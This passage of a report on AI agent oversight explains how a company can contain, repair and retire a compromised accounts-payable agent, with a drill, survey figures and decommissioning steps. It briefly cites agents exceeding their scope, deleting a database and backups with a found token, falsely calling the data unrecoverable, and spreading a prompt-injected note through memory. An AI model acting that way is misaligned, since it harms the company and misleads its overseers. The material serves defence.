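The outcome of some requests may be unknown. Zhou and Zhang note that if a payment timed out just before the emergency stop, revoking the agent's permission prevents another attempt but doesn't show whether the first one succeeded. A clerk should check with the bank before paying the invoice by hand.

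How the company recovers depends on what the agent did. The bank may be able to recall a payment to a fraudster, and a regular supplier that received too much can deduct the excess from its next invoice. If the agent emailed bank details to an outsider, the company can't undo the disclosure and has to warn the people affected. People or other agents may also have acted on what the agent told them. For example, a supplier might have shipped goods because the agent wrongly confirmed an order by email.

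A person should direct these repairs, because the agent would need the access that the company has just removed. The agent might also misjudge what is possible, as Replit's agent did when it said nobody could recover the database it had deleted.

### Secrets, memory and backups

The company should replace every secret the agent *could* have read, because the logs may not record everything it read. The NCSC includes API keys, OAuth grants, SSH keys (which give access to other computers) and logged-in sessions in an agent's blast radius. For the accounts-payable agent, the company should also search the invoices folder for secrets, since staff or suppliers may have sent passwords by email. It must isolate the agent before replacing any secrets, or the agent may be able to read the new ones too.

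The agent's memory needs cleaning too. If it saved a planted note on Monday, deleting that note may not be enough, because the agent might have repeated its contents in other notes. It is safer to restore the whole memory from a copy saved before Monday, and to delete any summaries the agent has passed to other agents since Monday. The poisoned email also has to be removed from the invoices folder before the agent restarts, though investigators should keep a copy.

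Backups protect data from an agent only if the agent can't delete them. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database because the token its agent found could delete both. A company should keep backups under a separate account whose credentials no agent can read, and set the storage to block deletions, even by an administrator, for a fixed period.

Backups, like logs, should be kept for longer than misuse is likely to go unnoticed. Otherwise every backup may contain records that the agent has altered. Restoring an old backup can also erase legitimate work. For example, restoring Sunday night's copy on Wednesday would lose two days of it. If the log reliably lists the agent's changes, the company can instead reverse them one by one, using the backup to look up the original values.

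Before the agent returns to work, the company should send the same poisoned invoice to a test copy of it to check that the repair worked. The agent shouldn't return with all its old freedom. It could go back to the first step of its gradual introduction, suggesting matches while a clerk makes the payments.

### A drill, and what counts as passing

The agencies ask organisations to test their procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from the compromise of an agent, but they don't set a time limit. A company can calculate one from the loss it is willing to bear. If it will accept losing $10,000 between the alarm and the payment block, the responder has:

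$10,000 ÷ (20 × $5,000 per hour) = 0.1 hours, or 6 minutes

For the drill, an organiser runs a copy of the accounts-payable agent on test versions of its four systems. The organiser has it take 20 actions, queue a payment for later and start a sub-agent, and also copies one of its tokens. At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, the organiser sets off an alarm without having warned the person on call. The company could use these pass marks:

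| What the organiser checks | Passing result |
|---|---|
| Time from the alarm to the payment block | 6 minutes or less |
| The copied token, used from another machine | The payments system refuses it |
| The queued payment | It doesn't go out |
| The sub-agent and any other copies | None can act or get a new token |
| The responders' list of what the agent did | It includes all 20 actions |
| The backup | Staff restore the supplier register using an account that no agent can reach |
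| Urgent invoices | Clerks pay them by hand the same day |

The last check matters because a company that can't pay its suppliers without the agent will be reluctant to stop it. Paying all 40 invoices by hand would take almost seven hours at ten minutes each, so the clerks need to keep the skill and the permissions to do it.

A drill on test systems can miss a mistake in the live ones, so the company should also try the payment block on the live system at a quiet time, by attempting a $1 payment to another account it owns.

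Few organisations seem to practise shutting down their AI systems. *The AI Security Gap*, from ISACA, a professional association for people in IT audit, security and governance, describes a 2026 poll in which only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. The poll drew more than 3,400 responses, and 56% of respondents didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, according to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). This doesn't mean that 56% of organisations would be slow, because some respondents may work in audit or privacy and not know what their IT colleagues can do. The questions also covered all AI systems, many of which can't act by themselves.

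### Delinea's survey of lingering access

Delinea (2026) surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees in eight countries, all at organisations that use AI and have at least 500 employees. As Help Net Security reports, 42% of the leaders said their organisation had no automatic way to remove AI access when a session ended. When an agent last accessed something outside its intended scope, fewer than one in five organisations detected it as it happened, and 55% took at least a day.

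Delinea sells software that controls what agents can access and for how long, so it benefits if companies find these figures alarming. Some of the organisations in the 42% still remove access on a schedule or after an audit, and others rely on employees to disconnect their tools. Delinea's headline figure, that 87% of IT leaders had seen an AI tool or agent go beyond its scope in the past year, includes suspected cases. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l'IA l'accès aux données sensibles ?* reports that about three quarters of those leaders had confirmed cases, which would be roughly 65% of the total.

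Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) similarly found that 32% of organisations could detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes by automated means, while 55% needed hours and manual work. But Cequence sells security products for agents too. ISACA has less to gain from sales of access controls, although it does sell AI training and credentials. Its poll supports the view that organisations are generally poorly prepared, but it doesn't directly test Delinea's 42% figure.

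If Delinea's detection figures are roughly right, many companies should work on noticing misuse before they work on token lifetimes. For a company that takes 24 hours to notice, a token that stays valid for another 15 minutes adds only about 1% to the time an intruder has.

### When a project ends, a role changes or an owner leaves

Most agents will stop work for ordinary reasons, so no alarm will prompt anyone to remove their access. Cequence reports that 31% of agent pilots had been paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned. It says many of these had left live credentials behind, but doesn't give a figure. Pogorelec (2026) warns in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* that dormant agents keep their credentials and access to systems, and lists unsecured triggers among the risks. If a forgotten agent starts whenever an email reaches a certain address, anyone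 who finds that address may be able to start it.

When a project finishes, the owner can retire its agent in this order:

1. Delete the schedules and triggers that start it, and let any work in progress finish.
2. Revoke its credentials in every system that accepts them, including any that the supplier holds.
3. Remove it from user groups, shared folders and lists of permitted network connections.
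4. Save the logs, then delete its memory and have the supplier confirm that it has deleted its own copies.
5. Mark the agent as retired in the registry, and never give its name to another agent. A new agent with the old name could inherit a permission that somebody forgot to remove, and its actions would be hard to tell apart from the old agent's in the logs.

Any attempt to log in as a retired agent should trigger an alert, because either a forgotten copy is still running or someone else has its credentials.

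Changing an agent's role is risky because it is easy to add the new permissions without removing the old ones. Suppose the company moves the accounts-payable agent to chasing customers who pay late. It now needs to email customers but no longer needs to pay suppliers. The owner should remove all its old permissions before granting new ones, as if one agent had left and another had joined. The agent should also start its new role with an empty memory. Otherwise it might reveal a supplier's prices to a customer, or carry a planted instruction into its new job.

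It can be appropriate for an agent with its own account to keep running after its owner leaves, provided somebody takes over. In October Delinea (2026) published a separate survey of 1,000 senior finance and finance technology leaders in the US and UK, 879 of whom used AI tools or agents in critical business applications. A "sizable share" reported agents that had kept operating after the person who deployed them left. Delinea's announcement doesn't include the percentage or the number of those agents that had a new owner. Only 22% of respondents had a single named owner for each application recorded in one system, which suggests many companies would struggle to find out whether an agent had a new owner.

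When the head of accounts payable resigns, their manager could become the agent's temporary owner on the same day. The permanent successor should read the permission table and the latest access review before accepting responsibility. If nobody accepts within two weeks, the company should suspend the agent but not delete it yet, in case other work depends on it. The company should also replace any key that the departing owner could have copied.
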